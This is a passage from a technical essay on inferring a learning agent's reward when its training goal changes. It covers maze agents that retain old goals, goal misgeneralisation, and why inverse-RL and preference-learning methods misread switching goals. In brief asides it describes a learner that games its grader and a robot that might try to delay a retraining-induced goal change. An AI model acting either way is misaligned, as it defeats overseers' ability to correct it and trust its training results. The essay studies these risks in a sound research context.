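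**Shared features grow stronger and limit learning about new ones.** Another agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses. The second stage strengthened its preference for red, but the agent valued crosses far less than one trained on red crosses alone did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

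Brown and Young built a model of these effects. Each colour and each shape has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the two. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, 1/τ, and then stops. The value of any feature f changes by

(1/τ − v_goal) × K(f, goal) / K(goal, goal)

where v_goal is the goal's value at the start of the stage. K measures how strongly training on the goal spills over to f or, in the denominator, to the goal itself. It can be negative, and training on diamonds makes crosses slightly less attractive. The researchers estimated K, τ and the starting values from the agents' choices, with one set of 57 parameters for all 298 agents. Their estimate of τ was 0.698, so training stops at a value of about 1.43.

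The formula explains blocking. An agent that already values red begins the second stage with part of the value it needs for a red cross, which leaves less for crosses to gain. The table applies the formula to the fitted parameters, so its figures are the model's predictions, not counts from the mazes. The last column covers only trials in which the agent takes one of the two objects.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond | Takes a cross rather than a diamond of the same colour |
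|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | −0.19 | 1.63 | −0.75 | 91% |
| Red diamonds only | 0.67 | −0.71 | 0.76 | 19% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 39% |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 73% |

Two of these agents finished their training on red crosses, and in both, the values of red and cross add up to about 1.43. They would go for a red cross equally often, so recordings from their last stage would look alike. But given a cross and a diamond of the same colour, one agent takes the cross 91% of the time. The other, which began with diamonds, takes it 39% of the time, so it would prefer a red diamond to the red cross it had just trained on. The second stage contained no diamonds, so wanting them never reduced the agent's reward.

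Swapping the order of the stages changes the last figure from 39% to 73%. If the two goals are blue diamonds and red crosses, which have nothing in common, the model predicts closer figures of 74% when the crosses come second and 66% when they come first. The real agents followed the same pattern, with order having a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature. The agents often valued crosses much less when the crosses came second.

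The model also suggests how much of an old goal remains after further training. It predicts that an agent trained on blue diamonds will go to a blue diamond 81% of the time when the diamond is the only object in the maze. After a second stage of training on red crosses, the predicted rate is still 76%, compared with 14% for an agent trained only on red crosses.

To find out how much history matters overall, Brown and Young compared their model with simpler versions. The full model correctly identified the preferred object in 87.7% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. A version given only the last stage was correct in 77.3%, which is strong evidence that earlier stages matter. A version given both stages but not their order was correct in 87.1%, so order added little on average. Some dilution of the effect of order is to be expected, since half of the 96 two-stage agents without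 distractors had two goals with no feature in common. Order mattered somewhat more in a harder test, where the researchers fitted each version to one-stage agents and used it to predict two-stage agents. The average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.185 for the full model, 0.202 without the order and 0.264 with only the last stage.

These are small agents in a simple world. The researchers used one network design and one learning algorithm, trained each agent only once, and never went beyond two stages. The patterns recur across dozens of related agents, so a single odd run could not have produced them, and the effects are secure for agents of this kind. The size of the effects is less certain, because much longer training might weaken old values, as the researchers point out. Values may also split neatly into colour and shape only because the objects do. *Toy models of initialisation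 effects on RL dynamics* (2026) illustrates a similar dependence on history in a mathematical model, where the strategies a learner tries first can determine which solution it ends up with. Language models also go through several stages of training, but the maze results don't show how strongly old values persist in them. The results do show that a learner can master its current training reward while keeping a goal from an earlier stage, so researchers can't assume without checking that a successful learner has dropped its old goals.

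### Whether varied training closes the gap

These failures might simply reflect narrow training, and there is good evidence that more varied training helps. In the world of apples and shields, an agent trained in 100-step episodes did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner during training, agents learned to head for the corner, and they kept doing so until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area in the training mazes.

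*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 mazes out of 100, and reaching it is worth 1. An agent that always heads for the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, this agent passes, although it earns nothing when the cheese is elsewhere. More generally, the paper proves that for returns between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass if the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the allowed shortfall.

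Their remedy is to select mazes by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the agent's own. While the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on more of those. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the minimum also comes within 0.02 of the best return on any mixture of the available mazes. The proof assumes that revealing mazes are available and that the reward is correct in them. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly drawn mazes, but they did not always prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal.

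For Brown and Young's agents, the equivalent would be to leave blue diamonds in the maze while training on red crosses, so that chasing a diamond wastes steps. In their model, such a distractor adds a term to the update that lowers the value of its features, and this term grows the more often the agent pursues the distractor. An old goal should therefore fade if its object stays available during training but earns no reward.

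Variety in training tasks could also have an effect that designers do not want. *Physics of RL* (2026) models a learner that can either just do each task or reason about how it will be graded. Skill at one task may help little with another, whereas the habit of thinking about the grader can carry over to all of them. As the number of tasks grows, this habit can come to dominate even if it was rare at first. The result depends on untested assumptions, in particular that thinking about the grader gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skill. If they hold, very broad training could bring the learner's goal closer to the reward signal without bringing it closer to the intended task.

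### What the schedule tells an observer

An observer can tell from the training schedule when the learner had a reason to change its goal, but not what the goal was before or after. The goal may lag behind the reward, as it did with the trees. It may also mix features of two stages, or persist after its stage ends, as the taste for blue diamonds did.

Giving each stage its own inferred reward does not solve this. If the second-stage mazes contain only red crosses, any value the agent might place on blue diamonds fits the recordings equally well. An observer has to test the current checkpoint with the old objects, preferably next to the new ones. The training score may not help either. It often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but it did not drop for some of Brown and Young's agents, because the new goal had a feature that they already pursued.

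The schedule is still useful to an observer who knows how agents of the same kind generalise. Once the parameters of the researchers' model are set, it needs only the schedule to predict an agent's choices, even between objects the agent never saw in training. But to set those parameters, the researchers had to watch hundreds of agents choose between pairs of objects. An engineer can do this when training runs are cheap, but someone with a single expensive learner would have to test that learner directly.

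## What goes wrong when one reward is fitted to a changing learner

An observer who has only one learner and doesn't know its training schedule may fit one reward to the whole record. No published experiment appears to have tried T-REX, LOGEL or similar methods on a learner whose training reward switched partway. The tests by Sheng and colleagues included changes of goal within an episode, but not between stages of training. The equations are explicit, though, so small examples can show what the methods would infer. In the examples below, the item-collecting robot's goal always matches its current training reward, so any error comes from the fitting.

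### A perfect ranking under the wrong reward

Suppose training rewards the robot for As up to the third checkpoint and for Bs after that. The robot improves at each task in turn. Its time is limited, so in the second stage it gets two fewer As for every three extra Bs.

| Checkpoint | Rewarded item | As | Bs | Return if A = 3, B = 5 | Return if A = 0, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
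| 2 | A | 5 | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 8 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 6 | 4 | 38 | 4 |
| 5 | B | 4 | 7 | 47 | 7 |
| 6 | B | 2 | 10 | 56 | 10 |

An observer who uses time-based ranking looks for a reward under which every checkpoint scores higher than all the earlier ones. Weights of 3 for an A and 5 for a B achieve this for all 15 pairs of checkpoints, even though the robot never had the goal these weights describe. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by 9 in reward, so the formula Brown and colleagues use in T-REX gives each neighbouring pair a 99.99% chance of being in the observed order.

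The robot's actual goal at the end, shown in the last column, fits less well. It gives the first three checkpoints the same return, so three of the 15 pairs are ties. Each tie has a probability of 50% and adds 0.69 to the ranking loss, however large the weights are. Together the ties add 2.08, while the total loss with weights of 3 and 5 is below 0.001. An observer who minimises the loss will therefore choose a false reward over the true current one.

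Any positive weight on A also ranks the checkpoints perfectly, as long as the weight on B is more than two-thirds as large. Among weights of the same overall size, an A-to-B ratio of 3 to 5 makes the smallest gap between checkpoints as wide as possible, so it is a natural choice for an observer who wants a clear ranking.

The error leads to bad choices when an agent has to trade one item for the other. If an agent trained on the inferred reward can have either 21 As or 12 Bs, it scores the As at 63 and the Bs at 60, so it takes the As, which are worth nothing under the current training reward. With some of the other weights, the agent would choose the Bs. But every reward that ranks all the checkpoints correctly gives As some value, so an agent trained on it would give up any number of Bs for enough As.

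### A reversal that no single reward can rank

Now suppose that there are only As, and that the reward for picking one up is 1 in the first stage and −1 in the second. The robot collects 2, 5 and 8 As at the first three checkpoints, then 7, 4 and 1 at the next three. A positive weight on A orders only 6 of the 15 pairs correctly, a negative weight orders 9 correctly, and a weight of zero makes every pair a tie. The ranking loss is smallest at a weight of about −0.08, but its value there is 10.22, barely below the 10.40 from giving every pair even odds. The observer would infer a faint dislike of As, although the robot first sought them and then avoided them.

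This change is visible because the robot's steps cancel. It gained three As from the first checkpoint to the second and lost three from the fourth to the fifth. No reward can make both steps improvements, because taking both would leave the robot with the same number of As as before, and so no better off. In general, one reward can rank a record perfectly unless some of the steps, each multiplied by a positive number, add up to zero. In the first example, each step either adds three As or removes two As and adds three Bs, and no such combination of these steps adds up to zero.

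Every extra feature makes cancellation less likely. If the robot in the second example had also picked up one more B at each checkpoint, a reward for Bs alone would rank all 15 pairs correctly, although neither stage rewarded Bs. T-REX gives its neural network whole game screens or robot states, where many things may change steadily during training. A perfect ranking is therefore weak evidence that the goal stayed the same.

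### How least squares mixes the goals

LOGEL, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, doesn't rank checkpoints but solves for one set of weights by least squares:

ŵ = (Σ ηₜ² GₜᵀGₜ)⁻¹ (Σ ηₜ GₜᵀΔₜ)

Here Δₜ is again the change in the policy's parameters, ηₜ the learning rate and Gₜ the features' rates of change. Suppose that the learner follows its gradient exactly, but that its reward at update t has its own weights wₜ. Then Δₜ = ηₜGₜwₜ. Substituting this into the formula, and writing Mₜ for ηₜ²GₜᵀGₜ, gives

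ŵ = (Σ Mₜ)⁻¹ (Σ Mₜwₜ)

The pooled estimate is thus an average of the learner's rewards at different times, weighted by the matrices Mₜ. These matrices grow with the square of the gradient, so an update with twice the gradient gets four times the weight.

For example, take a robot with one parameter for each item and a constant learning rate of 1. During ten early updates, raising a parameter by one unit brings in two more of its item, so each update has a weight of 4. The goal is (1, 0), meaning that an A is worth 1 and a B nothing. During ten late updates, the same change brings in only one more item, so each has a weight of 1, and the goal is (0, 1). The early updates have a total weight of 40 and the late ones 10, which gives

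ŵ = (40 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0, 1)) / 50 = (0.8, 0.2)

The robot spent half its updates learning to collect Bs and ended up wanting only Bs, but the observer infers that it values an A four times as much as a B.

Early updates can easily dominate in this way. Suppose that a single parameter sets the log-odds of taking an A over a B. If the robot takes the A with probability p, then p changes with the parameter at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 for a beginner at 50% and 0.0475 for a robot at 95%. After squaring, an update counts about 28 times as much at 50% as at 95%. A robot that has mastered the first stage therefore provides very little evidence about its new goal just after the switch.

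The overall fit hides how poorly the pooled estimate predicts the late updates. The squared lengths of the 20 changes add up to 50, and the pooled estimate leaves a residual of 16, so it accounts for 68% of the total. For the early updates, the residual is 3.2 against a total of 40. For the late ones, it is 12.8 against a total of 10, which is worse than predicting that the robot would not change.

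When LOGEL also has to estimate the learning rates, it keeps them above some small positive minimum. In the same example, it then infers the early goal, (1, 0), and sets the late learning rates to the minimum, as if the robot had almost stopped learning halfway through. The residual falls from 16 to about 10, so the fit improves to 80%, but the inferred reward moves further from the current goal.

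A matrix-weighted average can fall outside the range of the rewards it combines. Suppose one early update implies 2w_A + w_B = 2, which the goal (1, 0) satisfies, and two parameters in a late update imply w_A = 0 and w_B = 1. The least-squares solution is w_A = 0.33 and w_B = 1.17. This reward for a B is higher than the robot's in either stage.

### Why a good fit is no defence

Least squares can also miss a change completely. This happens if the curriculum's early rooms contain only As, its later rooms contain only Bs, and the training reward switches at the same time. The early updates imply that w_A is 1 but provide no evidence about w_B, and the reverse is true of the later ones. The pooled estimate is (1, 1), with a residual of zero, which implies that the robot values the two items equally, though it did not in either stage. At each stage the estimate is wrong only about the item that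 was absent, so an observer cannot detect the error from the training record, but could find it by offering the current robot an A and a B together.

Methods that let the reward change would not necessarily do better with such a record. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a time-varying reward is even harder to identify than a constant one, because the ambiguity can arise at every time step. One remedy it proposes is to choose the explanation with the fewest switches of reward. This is sensible when several explanations fit equally well, but it would select an explanation with no switches for the rooms of As and Bs.

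Some changes, such as a doubling of both weights, can go unnoticed without doing harm. A missed change does harm when the learner ranks some options differently at different stages, but the record contains too few situations where the difference matters.

### Treating the old goal as noise

Methods that fit a single reward can tolerate random errors in the ranking, but recordings from before a change of goal cause systematic errors. T-REX still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order, but Brown and colleagues produced those errors by swapping neighbours at random. Random errors pull the estimate in different directions and partly cancel as recordings accumulate. Recordings from an earlier stage all pull the estimate toward the earlier goal, so adding more of them makes it worse. In the least-squares example, using 40 early updates instead of ten would move the estimate from (0.8,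 0.2) to (0.94, 0.06).

In a full reversal, even the best weight puts 40% of the pairs in the wrong order, which also leaves little room for error. Brown and colleagues got mixed results at about this error rate when they used the online workers' verdicts on Atari recordings. T-REX succeeded in Beam Rider, but in Enduro, where 41% of the verdicts were wrong, the new agent scored 0.03 points, compared with 587 when it learned from the true ranking. Giles and Chan found tolerance for rough models of learning, but their finding doesn't cover a change of goal.

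The closest experimental test comes from language models. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. DPO uses the same formula as T-REX but compares two answers instead of two recordings. They assigned 10,000 pairs at random to 100 time steps. One automatic judge labelled the pairs from before a change point, and another labelled those from after it. They tested whether the trained model agreed with the second judge on new pairs.

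Ordinary DPO treats the outdated labels as noise. When the judges disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, this did no harm, since a version that gives older labels less weight did no better. But when they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the change came late, ordinary DPO trailed that version by as much as 20% in accuracy, because most of the labels came from the old judge and it had learned that judge's preferences. These results come from labels rather than a learner's behaviour, so the 70% figure may not apply to checkpoints.

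Son and colleagues also tried writing the time step into each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn when preferences had changed. This made no meaningful difference in a test where opinions drifted gradually from one country's to another's, which suggests that including time steps in the data is not enough if the method doesn't use them properly.

### Using only recent checkpoints

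The observer could discard old recordings that mislead the estimate, but would need to know how many to discard. With only the last ten updates, least squares gives exactly (0, 1), the robot's current goal. With the last 15, five of which come from the first stage, it gives (0.67, 0.33), which still favours As.

Gradual discounting avoids a sharp cut but involves a similar compromise. If each update counts 0.9 times as much as the next one, the estimate is (0.58, 0.42). With a factor of 0.7 it improves to (0.10, 0.90), but the last three updates then carry about 60% of the total weight. The example has no noise, but real recordings do, and relying on so few updates would make the estimate erratic.

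In a simulation by Son and colleagues, preferences stayed constant for 33 time steps, changed gradually for 33 and then stayed constant again. Discounting and a window of recent data both clearly outperformed ordinary DPO, and accuracy was similar across a wide range of discount factors. In a test with a language model, discounting did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change. In one set of tests, though, the researchers calculated the discount factor from the change point, which an observer would not usually know. Their mathematical guarantee also assumes a known limit on how much preferences change in total. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, compared with the square root for standard methods that assume a constant reward. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many labels instead of four times.

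Discarding the early checkpoints helps ranking less, because it removes the evidence that As are valuable without adding any evidence that they are worthless. In the last three checkpoints of the first example, the robot gives up two As for every three more Bs. The correct weights, 0 and 1, rank these checkpoints perfectly, but so do the misleading weights of 3 and 5. A reward of −1 for each A and nothing for each B also ranks them perfectly, though it describes a robot that dislikes As and doesn't care about Bs.

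Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general limit for no-regret learners. At each step, the observer predicts a reward of 1 for the learner's previous action and 0 for every other action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, choosing by these predictions falls short of the best fixed choice by at most 1 more in total than the learner does. So the learner's most recent action is a good guide to the best one, as long as the reward stays constant.

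A reward fitted only to recent recordings is a poor guide to anything beyond the learner's current behavior. Suppose a learner takes the same action every time. That action may be the only one with any value, or all actions may be equally good. The learner has no regret and behaves identically in either case, so no method can tell the two rewards apart. A robot that now takes only Bs may value As at 0 or at 0.9, and an observer would need to know which to predict what it will do when Bs run out. Recent recordings can also miss an old goal that the current task never involves, such as the preference for diamonds that some of Brown and Young's agents kept after training on red crosses.

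### A fixed reward as a summary

A more modest defence is that the pooled estimate summarises what the learner wanted over the whole period, even if it was never the learner's goal. Such a summary can be useful. For example, if half of a new robot's customers want As and half want Bs, and the robot can't find out which kind it is serving, it will do best on average by maximising the average of the two rewards.

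Krishnamurthy and Yin prove a result that supports this defence under certain conditions. If the learners' reward jumps among several possibilities much faster than the observer's estimate can move, the estimate converges to the average of those possibilities, each weighted by the share of time it applies in the long run. Their numerical examples don't test this result, because none includes a reward that switches.

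The pooled least-squares estimate usually differs from the time average, because it weights rewards by squared gradients instead of time. The robot with 20 updates spent equal time on its two goals, so the time average is (0.5, 0.5), but the pooled estimate is (0.8, 0.2). Given a choice between one A and two Bs, an agent maximising the time average would take the Bs, while one maximising the pooled estimate would take the A. The pooled estimate would therefore be the wrong reward for the robot with two kinds of customer.

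Even the time average is useful only if the future will contain the same mixture of goals as the past. This may be true of a person whose moods come and go, but a training schedule usually moves from one stage to the next without returning. The theorem also doesn't produce a stable average when the reward changes more slowly. If the reward changes about as fast as the estimate can move, the estimate keeps changing direction with it and never settles on a single function.

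## Whether a change of goal can be told from ordinary learning

An observer who wants to split a record of a learner's behaviour into stages, or discard its early part, needs to know when the learner's goal changed. The behaviour alone cannot show this. Any record can be explained by a series of new goals if the reward can take any form at any moment, and equally well by one constant reward if the learner can make any kind of mistake. The observer therefore has to rule out some of these explanations before looking at the data.

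### Two explanations that always fit

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* restates a 2021 result by Cao and colleagues. Take any policy that changes over time and gives every action some chance, and any function ν_t(s) that is zero at the end. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 would follow exactly this policy if its rewards were

r_t(s, a) = ln π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

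The terms in ν are potential-based shaping that varies over time, so every record has infinitely many explanations of this kind. With ν set to zero, the formula is Rawat and Rust's construction applied separately at each step. The robot with a constant goal and a rising β took the A in 50%, 73% and 95% of trials, and the formula instead explains these percentages with three successive goals, under which an A is worth 0, 1 and 3 more than a B.

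*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) gives the opposite result. It defines a *planner*, p, as whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the agent's biases, false beliefs and mistakes. An agent with reward R then follows the policy p(R). For any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner for which p(R) = π, namely the one that produces π whatever the reward. More data would not reveal the reward, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows the policy perfectly. The theorem also covers learners, because a state can include everything that has happened so far, which makes a whole training run a single policy.

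The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Some very short programs are poor explanations of the robot's behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and reproduces the recorded behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the robot did at each moment. These programs are short because they contain little beyond a description of the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce.

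Choosing the simplest explanation cannot even settle whether the robot likes As. A robot that wants As and skilfully collects them acts just like one that hates As and always does the opposite of what its reward favours. Reversing both the reward and the planner in this way leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Without any assumption about the planner, any policy an agent follows to serve the unknown reward will, for some reward, have a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

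Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the right explanation of a person is longer than the trivial ones, because it would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Artificial learners may be different. If a short learning algorithm and a simple reward produced the behaviour, that pair is also among the simplest explanations, although simplicity still doesn't single it out. An engineer can also read the learning algorithm in the code, but still has to make assumptions about how a network will generalise.

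### A slow learner or a strengthening goal

Suppose that the robot chooses repeatedly between an A and a B, and that an A is really worth 1 more. Let x be the log-odds of taking the A, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of taking the B. Each update moves x some fraction α of the way towards the reward gap g:

new x = old x + α(g − old x)

The robot starts at x = 0 and moves slowly through 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so it takes the A in 56%, 62%, 68% and 73% of trials. The table lists three explanations for this.

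| Update | New x | g, if α = 1 | α, if g = 1 | α, if g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/3 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1/5 |

An observer who assumes full updates (α = 1) infers that the goal becomes four times as strong, when in fact the goal is constant and the robot is slow to learn. All three explanations fit exactly. Even an observer who knows that the gap is constant can conclude only that it is at least 1.

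*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, explains that if a model omits part of the agent's state, the inferred reward may partly reflect the agent's beliefs or constraints. Here the model omits how much the robot has yet to learn.

A reversal is harder to explain as ordinary learning. Suppose x now falls from 1 to −0.5. With α between 0 and 1, x can only move towards g. The earlier rise requires g to be at least 1 and the fall requires it to be −0.5 or less, so no constant g fits both.

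To explain the reversal with a constant reward, the observer would need a more complicated account of learning. A robot that learns from samples might start avoiding As after a run of bad luck. The tree-chopping agent described earlier changed its behavior under a constant reward, after it had cut down nearly every tree and experienced the results. An observer who sees outcomes as well as actions can check whether experiences like these came before the reversal.

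### Limiting how the reward can change

We can narrow down the explanations by assuming that the reward seldom changes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* gives an algorithm that provably finds an explanation with the fewest switches. It works backwards from the end of the record, extending each stretch for as long as one reward can explain it, then starting a new stretch.

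They tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a five-by-five grid, where the reward switched five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches. The table shows its results when it had to estimate the policy from recordings. An agreement score of 1 means that the stages it found match the true stages perfectly, and a score of about 0 means that they match no better than chance. Each figure is an average over ten reward functions.

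| Recordings | Switches found | Agreement with the true stages |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

The method needs so much data because it estimates a separate policy for every step. With 200,000 recordings, an agent visits each square an average of about 8,000 times at any given step. The margin of error for the logarithm of a 20% probability is then about 0.14 at the confidence level the researchers chose, and some of the changes in reward were no larger than that. The algorithm never overcounted switches, so with too little data it makes a changing goal look more constant than it was. An engineer can collect enough recordings from a saved checkpoint by running it repeatedly, but nobody can collect millions of recordings of a person in one afternoon.

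Limiting the number of switches does not separate goals from skill, because the method assumes that the agent is fully competent at every step. It would report three switches for the slow learner above, because the log-odds took four different values and, in a task with a single repeated choice, each value requires a different reward.

The same researchers also tried assuming that every reward is a mixture of a few unknown features. They used an approximation that a computer can solve to search for rewards that explain the policy with as few features as possible. They tested this by inferring rewards in an open grid and using them to predict behaviour in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with squares that tend to trap the agent. In the grid with barriers, the log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 that the true rewards achieved. A constant reward scored −1.324 and dynamic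 IRL −1.355, both worse than the −1.285 from assuming that the agent would behave exactly as it had in the open grid. Inferring a reward with the wrong structure can therefore give worse predictions than not inferring one.

For the slow learner, this approach would find a single feature with a growing weight, which could reflect either greater skill or a stronger goal. But greater skill cannot change a weight's sign or the ratio between two weights, as long as the skill applies equally to everything the learner values.

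### Knowing how the learner learns

A known learning rule can reveal how much a learner values options it has abandoned. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, study learners that choose among slot machines with payoffs between 0 and 1. The observer sees which machines the learner plays but not what they pay. In one common algorithm, the learner plays every remaining machine once per round and drops a machine when its average payoff falls too far below the best. In round n of a run of T plays, the required shortfall is

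2√(2 ln T / n)

If T is 10,000, a machine that the learner drops in round 184 is about 0.63 worse than the best, and one that it drops in round 737 is about 0.32 worse. Guo and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the algorithm can estimate these gaps from a single run, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

How much an observer can infer depends on the details of the learner's algorithm. Another learner might play at random for a fixed period and then commit to the machine that looked best. It also loses little in the long run, but its choices show only which machine looked best, not by how much. Guo and colleagues also consider an observer who knows only that the learner plays bad machines about as rarely as a good algorithm would. Such an observer can't eliminate the error in estimates based only on the number of plays, however long the run.

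Even when we fully know a learner's rule, its behaviour may not reveal a change. The learner that drops machines never goes back to them, so it would behave the same way if a dropped machine began to pay more.

Petriconi and colleagues show how a known rule can distinguish growing certainty from a growing preference. In the family of learners they study, the probability of playing machine a is

v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a)

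where μ_a is the learner's estimate of the machine's payoff, σ_a is its uncertainty, v is a known increasing function, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer can calculate σ_a from the plays so far, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the payoffs. Inverting v and subtracting one machine from another eliminates κ and leaves the gap between the estimates.

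Suppose two machines have equal uncertainty σ, their estimated values differ by 1, and v is the cumulative normal distribution. As σ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the learner plays the better machine 60%, 69% and 84% of the time. An observer who ignored σ would see a strengthening preference, but one who accounted for it would recover a gap of 1 each time.

If the recovered gap moves, the learner may have received new evidence about constant payoffs, or the payoffs may have changed. The learning rule helps in interpreting the movement, because a learner that averages all its experience changes its estimates more and more slowly. After 100 plays of a machine, one more payoff moves the average only about 1% of the way toward that payoff. A slow reversal late in training could therefore follow from a change in the payoffs, but a sudden one would suggest that the observer has the wrong learning rule.

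With a strong enough assumption about learning, such as the one Krishnamurthy and Yin make, the observer need not limit the switches at all.

### Watching one checkpoint in several environments

Behaviour in a single environment determines neither the shaping terms in an agent's reward nor its rewards in situations that never arise, as *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for Boltzmann agents. Observing the agent in more environments can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not help when the planner is unknown, because the agent may be irrational in every environment.

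An observer who assumes that one β applies to all of a checkpoint's choices can learn more. Suppose the robot's log-odds are 1 for taking an A rather than nothing and 0.5 for taking a B rather than nothing. Doubling β would explain a later checkpoint with log-odds of 2 and 1, but no value of β would explain one with log-odds of 2 and −0.5. In the latter case, the robot may have changed its goal, or it may have learned about As before Bs, in which case the assumption of a single β was wrong.

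An engineer can stop the updates during these tests, which helps because the same policy then faces every environment. A person, by contrast, keeps learning during the tests.

### Counting the stage as part of the state

A critic might say that a switching goal is really one fixed reward function that depends on the stage. For example, the robot could have a single reward function that gives 1 for an A in stage one and 1 for a B in stage two. Any switching goal can be written this way by including the stage k in the state, which gives the fixed reward function R((s, k), a) = r_k(s, a).

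The two descriptions can still predict different behaviour if the learner plans ahead. Suppose the robot has one move left in stage one. It can take an A, or it can move two Bs to where it can collect both at the start of stage two. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot whose single reward covers both stages values the A at 1 and the preparation at 1.8, so it prepares. A robot that currently cares only about As takes the A, even if it knows that training will soon change its goal. It might also try to delay the change, because it would collect fewer As afterwards, whereas the robot with the single reward would welcome stage two if there were plenty of Bs.

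Foresight also matters for the preference reversals described earlier, in which a person plans one thing and then does another although their rewards stay the same. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16 and enjoy the benefits for 30. Under the same discounting rule as before, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, but once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. Someone who foresaw this would not buy the membership, so buying it and then not exercising suggests that the person did not anticipate the reversal.

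Many artificial learners cannot plan for the next stage because their returns stop at the end of a trial, so the better test for them is to change whatever is supposed to mark the stage. A mouse whose reward depends on thirst should seek water again when its thirst returns. If the robot's reward depends on the colour of the room, restoring the old colour should bring back its interest in As without further training. If training overwrote the old goal instead, restoring the colour should make no difference.

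Brown and Young's agents saw only the maze, with no separate marker of the training stage. An observer can still write down a reward that depends on the stage, but the stage then only labels which checkpoint is acting. Since the reward for each stage can be chosen independently of the others, such a reward can't be used to predict what the learner will want in the next stage.

### When the observer assumes only vanishing regret

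Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can infer under weaker assumptions about learning. A no-regret learner's total shortfall f(T) from the best fixed choice grows more slowly than the number of steps T. As an alternative, they consider a Boltzmann learner whose β is constant and whose estimates converge on the true reward.

The researchers judge the observer by three measures. The weakest requires only that the best action under the inferred reward be nearly as good as the truly best action. A stricter measure compares the full Boltzmann policies that the inferred and true rewards produce, and the strictest compares the rewards themselves. A guarantee in the table means that the observer's total error grows more slowly than T, so the average error per step shrinks towards zero.

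| Learner | Best action | Full Boltzmann policy | Reward values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Guarantee: error at most 1 + f(T) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Converging Boltzmann | Open, conjectured possible | Open, conjectured possible | Guarantee |

The same pattern holds for repeated single choices and for tasks with several states, except that with several states the first bound becomes the number of states plus f(T). The impossibility results follow from the earlier example of a learner that always takes the same action. An observer of a no-regret learner can therefore recover the best action but not the full reward.

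A Boltzmann learner keeps trying every action, so the observer can estimate the rewards by counting how often it has taken each one and inverting the Boltzmann formula. This requires knowing β and fixing the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the action probabilities unchanged. If the total error in the learner's estimates grows like √T, the total error in the observer's grows only slightly faster. The bound is weaker for actions the learner seldom takes.

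All of these results assume a constant reward. Suppose that in a record of T actions, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0 for the first half, and the rewards are swapped for the second half. Either action, taken throughout, earns T/2 in total, so a robot that always takes A matches the best fixed action and has no regret. Yet its latest action earns nothing under the current reward. When the reward can change, vanishing regret therefore doesn't guarantee that recent behaviour is a good guide to the current reward.

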